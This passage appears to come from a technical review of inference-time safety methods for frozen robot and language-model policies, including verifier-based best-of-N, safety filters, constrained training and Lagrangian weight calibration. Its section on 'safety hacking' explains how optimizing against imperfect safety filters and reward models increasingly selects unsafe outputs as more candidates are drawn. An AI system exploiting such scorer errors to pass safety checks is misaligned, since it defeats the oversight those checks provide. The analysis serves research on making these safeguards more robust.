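Khattar and colleagues also tried two remedies at N = 75. The first was soft best-of-N with β set to 0.5, 2, 8 or 16. They divided each score by the typical spread of scores within a set of candidates, so that a given β would have roughly the same effect for each verifier.

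| Verifier | Best-of-N: safe success / violations (%) | Soft version: safe success / violations (%) | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position errors | 44.5 / 9.8 | 45.8 / 8.2 | 2 |
| Arm too weak | 48.7 / 7.8 | 53.0 / 5.2 | 16 |
| Arm too strong | 47.8 / 9.5 | 52.2 / 7.2 | 8 |

The table shows the β that the paper highlights for each verifier. No single value was best for both measures with every verifier. The gains in safe success for the two verifiers with a faulty arm are about 1.5 times their standard errors, and picking the best of several settings makes gains look larger than they are.

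Soft selection with these two verifiers also had more safe successes than hard selection with the perfect verifier (49.8%). This may be chance, but softer selection may also have benefits besides correcting the verifier's errors, because always taking the action with the best next five steps isn't necessarily the best way to finish a task.

A β of 16 is still very selective. A candidate whose score is one typical spread below the top score is about nine million times less likely to be chosen than the top candidate, but one that is a tenth of a spread below is only five times less likely. The robot therefore mostly chooses among near-ties, where the verifier's ranking is least reliable. At β = 0.5, the robot lost most of the benefit of the verifier.

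Khalaf and colleagues found a larger benefit in a test with language models. They knew exactly how the score was wrong because they had reversed the relationship between predicted and true scores for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. With about 50 or more candidates, soft selection with the best β gave a true score around 10% higher than best-of-N did. Finding that β requires true scores for a sample of responses.

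The second remedy was to recalibrate the weights on safety and progress. For each faulty verifier, Khattar and colleagues fitted one pair of weights to saved candidates to maximize the average true score of the chosen actions. The table compares soft selection at β = 16 before and after recalibration.

| Verifier | Fitted weights, safety and progress | Safe success (%) | Violations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
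| Position errors | 0 and 8.4 | 45.5 → 47.7 | 8.5 → 9.2 |
| Arm too weak | 6.8 and 5.4 | 54.2 → 48.8 | 3.2 → 5.1 |
| Arm too strong | 5.8 and 12.1 | 52.3 → 53.9 | 5.4 → 4.4 |

With the new weights, 43 of 50 episodes in the human-safety group from the earlier reversal were safe successes at N = 75, compared with 34 for soft selection with the original weights. The improvement was small across all of the same verifier's test cases. Both measures got worse for the verifier that simulated too weak an arm.

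A higher safety weight also did not always mean fewer violations. With position errors, the fitting procedure gave the safety score no weight, and violations rose only slightly. The safety weight relative to progress and the violations both rose for the verifier with too weak an arm, and both fell for the one with too strong an arm. The weights alone may not explain this, because the new procedure also changed how strongly the robot favored higher-scoring actions. For the two verifiers with a faulty arm, it fitted the weights on only three cases.

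### Good accuracy on ordinary actions is not enough

The usual way to check a verifier, measuring how often it is right on a sample of ordinary actions, can mislead. Bakshi and Bose (2026) show why in *Goodhart in the Planner*. Their simulated robots chose actions using a score learned from comparisons between pairs of recorded movements. The score measured task performance, not safety, but the same problem applies to safety scores.

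One version, trained on 500 comparisons for opening a drawer, ranked 88% of new pairs correctly. But when the robot generated its own candidate plans, the correlation between their predicted and true scores was only 0.07. The recorded pairs included clearly good and bad movements, while the robot's candidates were small variations on one plan and much harder to rank.

Bakshi and Bose also tested best-of-N directly, generating candidates by adding noise to the policy's action. With a verifier trained on 500 comparisons, choosing among 16 or more candidates did worse than taking a single noisy action. On the drawer task, the average return was 530, compared with 755 for the single action. With 2,000 comparisons, selection helped at every N, but the designer could only have learned whether the verifier had enough data by testing it on the candidates it would have to rank.

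Adding a safety margin doesn't solve this problem. A designer might measure the verifier's errors on a test set and subtract enough from each score to cover 95% of them. That works for a randomly chosen action, but in a set of 75 candidates, about four will have errors beyond the margin, and those with overestimated scores are the most likely to be selected. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 robot verifiers, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) make the same point about conformal prediction, a common method for setting such margins. Its guarantee stops holding once the program selects actions by the verifier's own score. They recommend that developers search for inputs that a verifier wrongly accepts and report what they find.

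### Safety hacking

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) gives a theory of missed violations. In the system it studies, a safety filter rejects any language model output that scores below a threshold, and a reward model ranks the rest. The system returns the output with the highest reward, or nothing if the filter rejects them all. Safety-first selection has the same structure, filtering actions by predicted violations and ranking the rest by task progress.

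Let A be the set of accepted outputs that are truly safe, and B the set of those that are unsafe. Safety hacking occurs when the system returns an output from B. Wachi and colleagues define the upper tail Ψ_A(t) as the probability that a single draw from the policy is in A and has a reward score above t. Ψ_B(t) is the same probability for B.

For any t, the system is certain to return an unsafe output if no draw from A scores above t and at least one draw from B does. The probability of safety hacking is therefore at least

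(1 − Ψ_A(t))ᴺ − (1 − Ψ_A(t) − Ψ_B(t))ᴺ.

In the apple example, no safe movement scores above 0.8, but 2% of draws are flawed movements that do. If t = 0.8 and the filter accepts all three kinds of movement, the formula gives 1 − 0.98ᴺ, as in the table.

By the main theorem, the probability of safety hacking approaches 1 as N grows if there is a sequence of thresholds t_N for which N × Ψ_A(t_N) goes to zero and N × Ψ_B(t_N) goes to infinity. These two quantities are the expected numbers of safe and unsafe draws above the threshold. The condition holds, for example, if both sets have bell-shaped errors in their reward scores but the errors are more spread out in B.

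High average accuracy doesn't prevent safety hacking. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with two possible outputs, where the policy produces the unsafe one with probability ε, the filter accepts it, and the reward model ranks it slightly above the safe one. The average errors of the filter and the reward model approach zero as ε does, but the probability of safety hacking in N draws is 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. If ε is one in a thousand, that probability reaches 95% at 3,000 draws.

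The theorem can apply even when the reward model is right. If the unsafe action makes more progress, an accurate progress score will be higher for it. This seems a realistic worry for robots, because the direct path past someone's hand is often the quickest. Nobody appears to have measured the two tails for a robot, but the theory would predict the increase in missed choices with N if unsafe actions had the heavier tail.

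The theorem assumes that the N candidates are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that the program filters and ranks them once. It can describe a robot's choice among action chunks at a single moment, but not a whole episode, because each choice changes the situation in which the policy draws the next candidates.

### What decides whether more candidates make things worse

In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, 39% of the policy's outputs were safe, 1% were unsafe but passed the filter, and the filter rejected the other 60%. Errors in the reward score were five times larger for the unsafe outputs that passed than for the safe ones. Of the outputs the system returned, 2.3% were unsafe at N = 1 and 99.96% at N = 8,192. When the errors were the same size for both groups, the unsafe share fell to zero by N = 32.

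Choosing at random among the accepted outputs kept the rate of unsafe outputs near 2.5% for every number of candidates N. This is equivalent to masking with an imperfect score. Masking redistributes the removed actions' probability among those that remain, which here raises the probability of a missed unsafe action from 1% to 2.5%. But it doesn't rank the remaining actions, so generating more candidates doesn't add to the risk.

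The effect was smaller in the language-model experiment. Wachi and colleagues drew 256 responses to each of 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and used a separate classifier to decide which responses were truly unsafe. With the Beaver reward model, safety hacking rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With the Skywork reward model, it fell to 6.8%, although the responses, filter and safety labels were the same. Skywork gave the highest scores to safe responses more often.

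In some of these failures, every response that passed the filter was unsafe, so better ranking would not have helped. At N = 256, this happened for 1.6% of prompts with either reward model. In the other failures, the system ranked an unsafe response above an available safe one, which happened 11.7% of the time with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork.

Wachi and colleagues also prove a limit on safety hacking that doesn't depend on N. Let κ be the share of accepted outputs that are unsafe, and let χ² be the average squared relative change that selection makes to the probabilities of accepted outputs. The probability of returning an unsafe output differs from κ by at most

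√(χ² κ (1 − κ)).

If κ is 2.5% and χ² is 1, the risk is at most 18%. With best-of-N, χ² can grow without limit as N increases. With soft best-of-N, χ² is bounded if β is fixed and the scores are bounded, but the bound is very loose when β is large.

Their own method, constrained pessimistic sampling, keeps χ² small by weighting each accepted output in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a cutoff, rather than exponentially. In the simulated example, its safety-hacking rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% for every N. With Skywork, however, it returned an unsafe response 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for best-of-N. Skywork's top-ranked responses were usually safe, so choosing them less often made the system less safe.

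## Why does a frozen policy lose success, and does training with the constraint avoid it?

Masking lowered task success by seven points in SafeDec's main tests. The robot moved almost exactly as the program predicted in those tests, so errors in the safety score can't be the only reason for the loss. The table lists four possible causes and a test that would identify each.

| Cause | Example | Test |
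|---|---|---|
| The rule closes the only route, or the only short one | The detour takes longer than the time limit | A planner that knows the map and obeys the rule also fails |
| The checker forbids safe actions | The mask removes a move that would have kept the rule | Run the removed moves in a copy of the simulator and count how many break the rule |
| A heavy weight on a graded score | The robot backs away from a distant zone, or stalls | Success recovers when the designer caps the score or switches to masking |
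| The policy reaches unfamiliar situations | The robot turns away from a doorway and then wanders | The policy still fails from there after the rule is lifted, while a planner succeeds |

If the safety rule itself closes a route, no change of method can recover it. The strictness of the checker, however, is partly a design choice. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) assume that a person near a robot arm may move in any direction at up to a maximum speed. The arm therefore slows down even near someone who is standing still, which may be worthwhile but makes the task take longer.

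With a simulator, a researcher could sort failed episodes by cause. A planner that obeys the rule would first try each task from the start, to check that the task can be done under the rule. If the planner succeeded, the researcher would copy the simulation at the moment the program last changed the policy's action, remove the rule, and let the policy continue. If the policy still failed, the changes had probably left it in a state it couldn't handle. The test needs a control, because SafeDec's policies failed about one task in five even without a rule. For the control, the researcher could start the policy at the same distance from the target, but on a route it had followed without any changes to its actions.

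### Situations the policy never saw

A policy trained by imitation has learned only from the states its demonstrators visited. SPOC's demonstrations were shortest paths, so they would rarely show a robot turning away from an open doorway or backing out of a corridor that leads to the target. A safety rule can force the robot to do both. The camera view is then unlike anything in the training data, and the policy's next action may take the robot somewhere even less familiar. Researchers call this mismatch between training and deployment distribution shift. If each detour carried a 5% risk that the policy never got back on course, five detours per episode would make it lose 23% of its successes.

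Reinforcement learning gives a policy some practice at recovering from its mistakes, because it learns from the states those mistakes lead to. Yüksel and Aksaray use this to explain why SPOC lost 10 points in their three-region test with the funnel-based second policy, while Flare, which is SPOC fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, lost only one. Flare's 99% success also shows that the laptop was still reachable under the rule, so a blocked route can't explain SPOC's loss. This is good evidence for distribution shift, but it comes from one house, and Flare lost more than SPOC in SafeDec's geofence tests.

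The policy's memory can also differ from its training data. Many of these policies take earlier camera images as input, and some also take their own earlier actions. Kapoor and colleagues argue that changing an action after the policy has chosen it creates a mismatch between the model's internal state and what the robot did. They give this as a reason to change the probabilities before sampling.

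The argument depends on which action the program records. Suppose the policy chooses "ahead" and fallback filtering turns the robot left. If the program records "ahead", the history is false, because the images show a turn. If it records the turn, the history is accurate, though the policy might rarely have produced it. Masking always gives an accurate history, but it can give a very unlikely one. In the corridor example, the mask forced a sequence of six moves that the policy would have chosen about once in a million tries. Keeping each step's distribution as close as possible to the policy's doesn't prevent this. A researcher could measure the effect by clearing the policy's history after such a sequence and checking whether the policy recovers.

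### Slowing down instead of turning aside

If unfamiliar states cause much of the loss, a safety filter should do better by keeping the robot on the path the policy planned. Römer and colleagues built such a filter for diffusion and flow-matching policies that control a robot arm near people. They call it path-consistent safety filtering, or PACS. It works as follows:

1. The program converts the policy's action chunk into a series of joint positions and computes the fastest smooth trajectory through them that respects the arm's limits.
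2. Up to 1,000 times a second, it takes the next short stretch of this trajectory and adds a braking manoeuvre that stops the arm on the same path.
3. It computes all the space the arm could occupy during this motion and all the space a person could reach in the same time, allowing for sensor delay and measurement errors.
4. If the motion passes the safety check, the arm carries on. Otherwise it performs the last braking manoeuvre that passed.

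For tasks without contact, the arm must stop before the two spaces can overlap. For tasks with contact, its kinetic energy must stay below an injury limit, such as 0.265 joules for a hand free to move away and 0.001 joules for a fork near the eye. The arm never moves without a verified way to stop, so the guarantee follows by induction, as it did for deadlines.

Braking could itself create an unfamiliar situation if the policy had been trained only on a moving arm. Römer and colleagues therefore give the policy camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so a slow arm looks much like a fast one.

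Tests of the filter on a real robot arm used 30 runs per row. In the sorting task, the arm puts red blocks in a box while a person takes the green ones. In the handover task, it takes blocks from a moving hand, and in the feeding task, it puts a fork into the mouth of a printed face. SmolVLA is a small flow-matching policy that also reads instructions.

| Task and policy | Success, filter off (%) | Success, filter on (%) | Time in an unsafe state, filter off (%) |
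|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77 | 80 | 67 |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100 | 97 | 32 |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77 | 80 | 41 |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63 | 63 | 85 |

With the filter on, the arm was never in an unsafe state, and success hardly changed. Without it, every run included some unsafe time, so safe success was zero. "Unsafe" means that a harmful contact was possible if the person moved in the worst way, so these figures are not collision rates.

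The most direct evidence about distribution shift comes from comparing PACS with a control barrier function, which pushes the arm away from the person. In the sorting task, the arm succeeded in 24 of 30 runs with PACS and 13 of 30 with the barrier function, a difference of about three standard errors. Römer and colleagues plotted the hand's path in a random selection of runs and found that the barrier function often pushed it into regions that the training data didn't cover, and the policy struggled to return from them. The two filters also judge danger differently, so a difference in strictness may explain part of the gap.

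In simulation, the arm attempted three standard tasks, 100 times each, while a ball moved across the table. Average success was 70% with the PACS filter switched off, 69% when it forbade contact and 72% when it allowed gentle contact. With the barrier function, average success was 4%. A version of PACS that planned a separate trajectory for each action in the chunk reached only 41% without contact and 44% with gentle contact. It was just as safe, so the 28-point difference comes from how closely the arm followed the policy's plan.

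The 70% baseline is already below the 91% that the policy reached with its usual controller. Römer and colleagues attribute the drop to small errors in converting hand positions into joint angles. PACS preserved the converted system's success rate, but a user who switched from the usual controller would still lose about 20 points.

Braking also works only if the obstacle eventually moves. A household robot that stopped in front of a marked zone would stand there until the episode ended. Römer and colleagues designed PACS for moving obstacles and left static ones, which require a new route, to future work. Pushing the arm aside can help with static obstacles, as it did when AEGIS raised π0.5's task success.

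### Training with the filter in place

Another way to avoid unfamiliar situations is to make the filter part of training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent trained this way can perform as well as the best agent that obeys the rule.

Their argument starts from the largest set of states in which the agent can still avoid failure forever. A fast car one metre from a wall may already be outside this set, even though it hasn't hit anything. An action is safe if every possible outcome stays inside the set. A perfect filter φ takes the state s and the agent's proposed action a and returns

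φ(s, a) = a if a is safe, and some safe action otherwise.

The filter therefore blocks every unsafe action and never changes a safe one. During training, the filter is part of the agent's environment. If the agent proposes driving into a wall and the filter brakes instead, the agent observes the result of braking and receives the reward for it.

Training with the filter does not lower the highest reward a safe agent can achieve in the long run. The filter lets only safe actions through, so no agent behind it can earn more than the best safe agent. The best safe agent never triggers the filter, so it earns the same with or without it. Therefore, if a learning algorithm comes within ε of the best reward behind the filter, the resulting behaviour also earns within ε of the best safe agent's reward.

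The theorem requires a perfect filter, a safe starting state, bounded rewards, and rules and dynamics that don't change over time. The agent must keep the same filter after training. A filter that also rejects safe actions can lower the best achievable reward, because the best safe agent may need one of those actions. The theorem also describes the outcome of training only if the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy, which may not happen with large networks.

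None of this protects a frozen policy, because it was trained without the filter and learned which actions work when the robot carries them out as chosen. Oh and colleagues call their policy "filter-agnostic" because it isn't told about the filter, but it still learns from the filter's effects. They cite earlier studies in which policies unaware of their filter kept proposing unsafe actions, so the system switched back and forth between the policy and the override.

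Suppose a mug is 10 steps away through a forbidden zone and 20 steps away by a detour. The reward for reaching it starts at 1 and shrinks by 5% with each step. The direct route earns 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, and the detour earns 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. A frozen policy heads for the zone, the filter turns it left, and the policy turns back to the right. This repeats until the episode ends, so the policy earns no reward.

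The filtered policy's task success is 0.60 lower than the unconstrained agent's. The rule accounts for 0.24 of this, which even the best agent that follows the rule would lose. The other 0.36 is lost because the policy doesn't take the detour, and training with the filter could recover it. Attributing the full 0.60 to the rule would make its effect look 2.5 times as large as it is.

Most published results compare the modified policy with the unmodified one, so they mix the two kinds of loss. The seven points of success that masking lost in SafeDec's tests could come mostly from routes the rule closed or mostly from the policy adapting poorly. We can't separate the two using the unmodified policy's success rate, because that policy isn't the best possible agent even without a rule. A skilled agent that obeys the rule might complete more tasks than SPOC does without it.

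Oh and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated three-wheeled car that had to reach a goal among four pillars in one task and circle as fast as possible inside a square wall in the other. The filter simulated each proposed action, followed by a learned fallback policy, and accepted the action if the car could then stop safely. With this filter, the car never broke the safety rule in five training runs per task. In the goal task, its final reward matched that of an agent trained without the filter, and in the circling task it learned faster and earned a higher final reward. A less reliable filter, which used a neural network to judge each state, allowed some violations, but fewer than training without a filter.

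The nominally unconstrained comparison agent also learned to avoid violations, because each one ended its episode and cut off future reward. In the goal task, the shortest path was often clear anyway. Neither comparison method was a policy trained without the filter and then run behind it, so the experiment doesn't measure how much success a frozen policy would have lost.

Ma and colleagues come closer to that comparison with ActSafeGuard, although they trained by imitation, which the theorem doesn't cover. Without correction, their second model, Fast-WAM, stayed within the joint-angle limits in only 23% of time steps. The table gives its average success over 400 episodes.

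| Method | Angle limits (%) | Angle and movement limits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 83.25 | 83.25 |
| Projection, at run time only | 76.25 | 75.50 |
| Clipping, at run time only | 79.50 | 81.75 |
| ActSafeGuard, in training and at run time | 82.00 | 83.00 |

Training with the correction in place avoided nearly all of the loss from projection. It beat projection by 2.0 and 2.6 standard errors, but its leads over clipping could be chance. Projection caused almost no loss with π0.5, which broke the limits less often. Fast-WAM may have lost more because projection had to change its actions more often. Training also did better in the text games, where agents that learned with an artificial conscience lost 2 points and frozen agents lost 10 with mixing, at a similar level of violations.

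### Training against a safety cost

Training can also discourage violations without blocking any actions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this in *SafeVLA* for robots that follow written instructions. They define the safety requirements, place the robot in situations that bring out a variety of unsafe behaviours, train it with reinforcement learning under cost constraints, and test the result.

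The training problem is a constrained Markov decision process. The policy π should earn the highest possible task reward J(π) while its average cost Cᵢ(π) for each kind of hazard stays within a budget bᵢ. Methods of this kind usually combine everything into one quantity,

J(π) − Σᵢ λᵢ (Cᵢ(π) − bᵢ).

Each λᵢ is a penalty weight that rises while the cost is over budget and falls while it is under, but never below zero. It resembles a safety weight, except that it shapes what the policy learns instead of changing its action probabilities after training. The policy can therefore learn a different way to do the task, such as reaching for a cup from the side that has no vase.

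Papernotes' summary of *SafeVLA* reports an 83.58% reduction in safety cost and a 3.85% gain in task performance. Nguyen and colleagues' measurements on a fetching task support a large benefit from safety training. The safety-trained policy's success rate was 26 points higher than that of the reweighted task-trained policy, at a similar average safety cost (3.47 compared with 2.97).

Some of this difference arose because the crude score in that experiment made the robot stop early. The safety-trained policy may also have benefited from additional practice at the task, apart from any effect of the constraint.

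SafeDec found much less benefit from SafeVLA's safety training on two hazards, fragile objects and dangerous objects. SafeVLA's safety cost was 0.205, no lower than the 0.192 for unmodified Flare, though its success rate was higher, at 86.5% compared with 82.0%. The two hazards may have been rare in the test scenes, or SafeVLA may mainly improve on other hazards, such as blind corners.

A cost budget is also weaker than a filter's guarantee. If the budget is an average cost of 1 per episode, a robot stays within it even if it has 99 episodes with zero cost and one with a cost of 100. Oh and colleagues object to such budgets because they permit rare disasters. Hu and colleagues add that a policy trained this way has no mechanism to enforce a boundary while the robot is running.

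Later methods try to improve the training. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a video model to predict the safety costs of future actions. *ShieldVLA* trains a network to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe. The policy learns to pursue the task where the robot can stay safe and to recover near unsafe states, so it doesn't have to trade reward against cost everywhere. Across five benchmarks, *ShieldVLA* lowered safety cost by 57% on average and raised the success rate by 0.13 compared with SafeVLA. Training can therefore reduce violations and failures further than SafeVLA did.

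Training with the constraint gives up the ability to adopt a new rule immediately. Kapoor and colleagues point out that SafeVLA can't follow a different rule at test time because its rules are part of its training data and objective. A policy trained to take the forbidden zones as an input could accept new zones, but not a new kind of rule. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that constrained training reduces how often a robot needs intervention at run time, which is a reason to use both constrained training and run-time intervention. When Kapoor and colleagues added masking to SafeVLA, its safety cost fell from 0.205 to 0.015 and its success from 86.5% to 82.0%.

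## How should the safety weight be set?

A designer can set the safety weight in four main ways. The first is to run the policy at several constant weights and keep the one that does best. The second is to state a required level of safety and solve for the weight that reaches it. The third is to replace the weight with a threshold and permit only actions whose safety scores meet it. The fourth is to recompute the weight in every state.

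The simplest method is to sweep over constant weights, but the result may not carry over to another policy. In SafeDec's sweep, task success peaked at a weight of 10 for one policy and fell throughout the range for the other. A sweep also measures averages over many situations, and the same constant can be far too weak in one situation and needlessly strong in another.

### The weight that a safety level requires

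Suppose the robot has one safe action and one unsafe one. The policy gives the safe action probability p, and the two safety scores differ by d. Reweighting multiplies the odds of the safe action, p/(1 − p), by exp(w × d). If the designer requires the safe action to have probability q, the weight has to be

w = [log(q/(1 − q)) − log(p/(1 − p))] / d.

With a yes-or-no score, d is 1. The table shows the weight needed for q = 0.95. It also shows what happens if the designer uses 2.94 everywhere, which is the right weight for a policy with no preference.

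| Policy's probability of the safe action | Weight needed for 95% | Safe probability at weight 2.94 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.999 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.994 |
| 0.50 | 2.94 | 0.95 |
| 0.10 | 5.14 | 0.68 |
| 0.01 | 7.54 | 0.16 |

A constant weight is least effective where the policy gives the unsafe action the highest probability. A weight of 7.54 would satisfy every row. With a yes-or-no score, a weight this high does little harm in the other rows, but with a graded score it also pushes the robot towards the action with the widest safety margin. In the earlier example with three actions, a graded score needs a weight of 11.8 to reach 95% safety, and the robot then backs up with probability 0.80 and turns with probability 0.15. A yes-or-no score reaches 95% at a weight of 3.79, and the robot backs up with probability 0.32 and turns with probability 0.63, which keeps the policy's preference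 for turning.

The per-step safety requirement must also account for the number of dangerous steps in an episode. If the robot should get through 20 dangerous steps safely 95% of the time, it needs to choose a safe action with probability 0.9974 at each one. For a policy with no preference between the safe and unsafe actions, this raises the required weight from 2.94, which is enough for a single step, to 5.96.

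A program can solve for the weight separately in each state. The total probability of the actions that score as safe never falls as the weight rises, so a few rounds of bisection find the smallest weight that brings this probability up to the required level. If the policy already meets that level, the weight is zero and the action probabilities don't change. If no action scores as safe, no weight can meet the requirement.

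If the designer only requires a certain average level of safety over all states, and the robot visits each state as often as before, one constant weight still meets the requirement with the smallest average KL divergence from the policy. The proof is the same as for a single step. The constant allows more risk in states where the policy strongly prefers the unsafe action and offsets it with lower risk in the others. This doesn't help an owner who wants the robot to stay out of the nursery, because extra caution in the hallway doesn't make up for entering the nursery.

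The probabilistic shield of Yang and colleagues fixes the weight at 1, which doesn't enforce a particular level of safety either. If the policy gives probability 0.1 to an action that is 99% safe and 0.9 to one that is 50% safe, the shield raises the safer action's probability to only 0.18.

### LARA

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, solve for a constant weight from an average safety requirement. Their method, LARA, steers a frozen language model. A trained reward model gives each response y to a prompt x a helpfulness score r(x,y), and a trained cost model gives it a harm score c(x,y). The aim is to find the distribution over responses, q, that maximises

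average r − η × KL(q‖p), subject to average c ≤ b,

where p is the frozen model's distribution, b is the budget for harm and η sets how strongly the objective discourages changes to the model. The solution has the form

q(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) exp((r(x,y) − λ c(x,y)) / η).

This is reweighting with two scores at once. The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of harm, measured in units of helpfulness, and λ/η is the safety weight. As λ rises, the average cost falls, at a rate equal to the average variance of the cost within a prompt divided by η. The search for the right distribution therefore becomes a search for one number, which works as follows:

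1. The frozen model writes 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts, and the two models score them all.
2. For a trial value of λ, the program weights each prompt's responses in proportion to exp((r − λc)/η) and computes the average cost.
3. If the cost is over budget, the program raises λ, and otherwise it lowers it. It repeats step 2 until the cost matches the budget.

The search tests every trial value of λ on the same saved responses. Chittepu and colleagues also repeat the search on 10,000 random resamples of the data and use the 97.5th percentile of the results, which takes about two minutes. They intend this to protect against deployment prompts that differ from the calibration prompts. But resampling only shows how much λ depends on which prompts happened to be in the sample, and it can't reveal the effect of a kind of prompt that is missing.

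### What the guarantee covers

The finite-sample theorem limits the error in λ. With N prompts and K responses to each, the estimate lies within ε/μ of the true value with probability at least 1 − α, where

ε = 2C √(2 log(2(N + 1)/α) / N) + C²Λ/(ηN) + (C/√K) (exp(2M) + exp(4M)/2).

The helpfulness scores lie between −R and R, the costs lie between −C and C, the search covers values of λ from 0 to Λ, and M is (R + ΛC)/η. The number μ is a lower limit on how fast the average cost falls as λ rises. The theorem also requires ε to be smaller than μ times the distance from the true λ to the nearer end of the search range.

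The bound is extremely loose. Suppose R, C and η are all 1 and Λ is 2. With 2,000 prompts and α = 0.05, the first term is 0.21, which is reasonable, but with 20 responses per prompt, the last term is about 18,000. The theorem's condition also requires K to be above 6.6 billion for these values. The theorem shows that the estimate converges as the samples grow, but using only 20 responses has to be justified by experiments.

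The theorem also concerns λ, not the cost of the responses the system finally returns. The theory describes a reweighted distribution, but Chittepu and colleagues used best-of-20, which always takes the response with the highest r − λc. They warn that drawing fewer responses than in calibration would make λ too aggressive.

### LARA's results

The table shows the multiplier and the resulting average cost for a range of budgets. The frozen policy is Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. A lower cost means safer actions.

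| Cost budget | Multiplier λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | – |

The system met every achievable budget. Near the lowest cost the frozen model can reach, the multiplier λ rises tenfold to reduce cost by only another 0.14. A sudden jump in λ is therefore a useful warning that the budget is almost impossible for this policy to meet.

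Chittepu and colleagues report that multipliers below the calibrated value result in costs over budget, but the costs in their table are all somewhat under budget. Interpolating between neighbouring rows suggests that a multiplier of about 0.42 would have met the budget of −4, compared with the calibrated 0.61. The method is slightly more cautious than necessary, as expected from taking a high percentile.

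They then compared methods on 1,024 test prompts, using a separate pair of trained models to rate helpfulness and harm. Best-of-20 with the calibrated multiplier gave the best trade-off among the frozen-model methods. Responses were very harmful with λ = 0, while those with λ = 2 were less helpful than with the calibrated multiplier and only marginally safer. The calibrated version was more helpful than SafeDPO, a fine-tuning method, and about as harmless. Safe-RLHF, which trains the model with the constraint, did best overall.

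GPT-4o-mini, a general language model used as a judge, rated the three multipliers almost the same. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the trained raters. It seems to rate both as a single overall quality. This is plausible, but the result would be the same if a multiplier improved the trained cost score more than it improved real safety. The calibration can't detect that gap because it treats the cost model's scores as correct. When researchers recalibrated the weights of faulty robot verifiers, violations rose in some cases.

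### Would one multiplier work for a robot?

LARA's theory treats a complete response as a single choice. A robot chooses one action at a time, and each action changes the situation it faces next, so raising the safety weight might not lower its average violation rate.

A binary search that raises the safety weight whenever violations are over budget can steadily increase violations. Suppose a robot can enter a wide corridor, where its next position is 0.5 metres from the nearest zone, or a narrow one, where it is 0.3 metres away. The wide corridor later leads past the nursery door, where the robot breaks the rule 40% of the time, and the narrow one is safe throughout. Without a safety weight, a policy that picks each corridor half the time breaks the rule in 20% of runs. With a weight of 10 on the distance at the next step, it takes the wide corridor 88% of the time and breaks the rule in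 35% of runs.

The score therefore has to estimate the total cost of the rest of the journey. LARA's tests of token-by-token methods support this, though Chittepu and colleagues describe these methods as a heuristic without the exact guarantee. The methods were less helpful than the unsteered model when they judged partial responses with a model trained on complete responses, or with one trained on partial responses that were given the complete response's label. The best token-level method instead trained a network to predict the future score from a partial response.

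For LARA to carry over, someone would have to show that violations in actual runs fall as the weight rises, and that a weight calibrated in one set of homes stays within its budget in other homes. The calibration would also need runs at the weights it considers, because saved runs of the frozen policy rarely visit the places where a strongly reweighted robot ends up. Finally, a limit on average cost is a weak requirement for a machine that can do serious damage in a single failure, and Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss rare but severe failures.

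### The same formula with a fairness score

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* applies reweighting to a sequential problem with a different score. A frozen agent has learned to maximise the sum of several rewards, such as the harvest from four crops, and the designer wants a more even division. The shaped policy is

π′(a|s,R) ∝ π(a|s) exp(λ Q(s,R,a)),

where R lists the rewards collected so far and λ is now the weight on fairness. A small network learns Q, an estimate of how much the action will add to a measure of welfare that counts the smallest total most. The same action can score well or badly depending on R. If the totals stand at 10 and 2, a unit for the second is worth more than a unit for the first, and with totals of 2 and 10 the order is reversed. The network learns from the frozen agent's own runs with a few random actions mixed in.

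The tests covered a model of two endangered species, a maze of four rooms with three resources, and a field with four crops. The table shows total reward and inequality in the maze and the field for agents trained with three standard algorithms. Inequality is the spread of the rewards relative to their average.

| Environment and algorithm | Total reward | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, PPO | 290 → 296 | 0.87 → 0.64 |
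| Four rooms, A2C | 281 → 269 | 0.66 → 0.57 |
| Four rooms, DQN | 286 → 287 | 0.75 → 0.58 |
| Crops, PPO | 700 → 804 | 1.00 → 0.88 |
| Crops, A2C | 600 → 695 | 1.00 → 0.92 |
| Crops, DQN | 530 → 639 | 0.95 → 0.93 |

Total reward rose in five of the six cases, so adding a second score doesn't always reduce task performance. But the welfare measure also rises whenever any of the rewards does, so it partly measures task performance, which a safety score usually doesn't. The gains in fairness were also modest. In the crop field, the shaped PPO agent still earned almost nothing from its worst crop (0.03), while a PPO agent trained for fairness earned 52, though its total reward was only 483.

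The paper doesn't state the weights it used or give results at other weights, so it doesn't show how reward changes as the weight grows.

Before applying the weight, the program rescales the scores in each state to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This makes a given weight similarly strong in every state, but it also magnifies trivial differences, so the weight on the original scores is in effect highest where the choice matters least for safety. For example, if a state has two actions, scores of 0.500 and 0.501 become −1 and 1, just as scores of 0 and 1 do. At a weight of 1, the program multiplies the odds of choosing the higher-scoring action by 7.4 in both cases.

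### Thresholds relative to the safest action

A threshold on risk avoids changing the policy's choices over small differences in risk. An absolute threshold might permit only actions with at most a 5% chance of breaking the rule. In a dangerous state, every action might exceed that limit, which would leave the robot with no permitted action.

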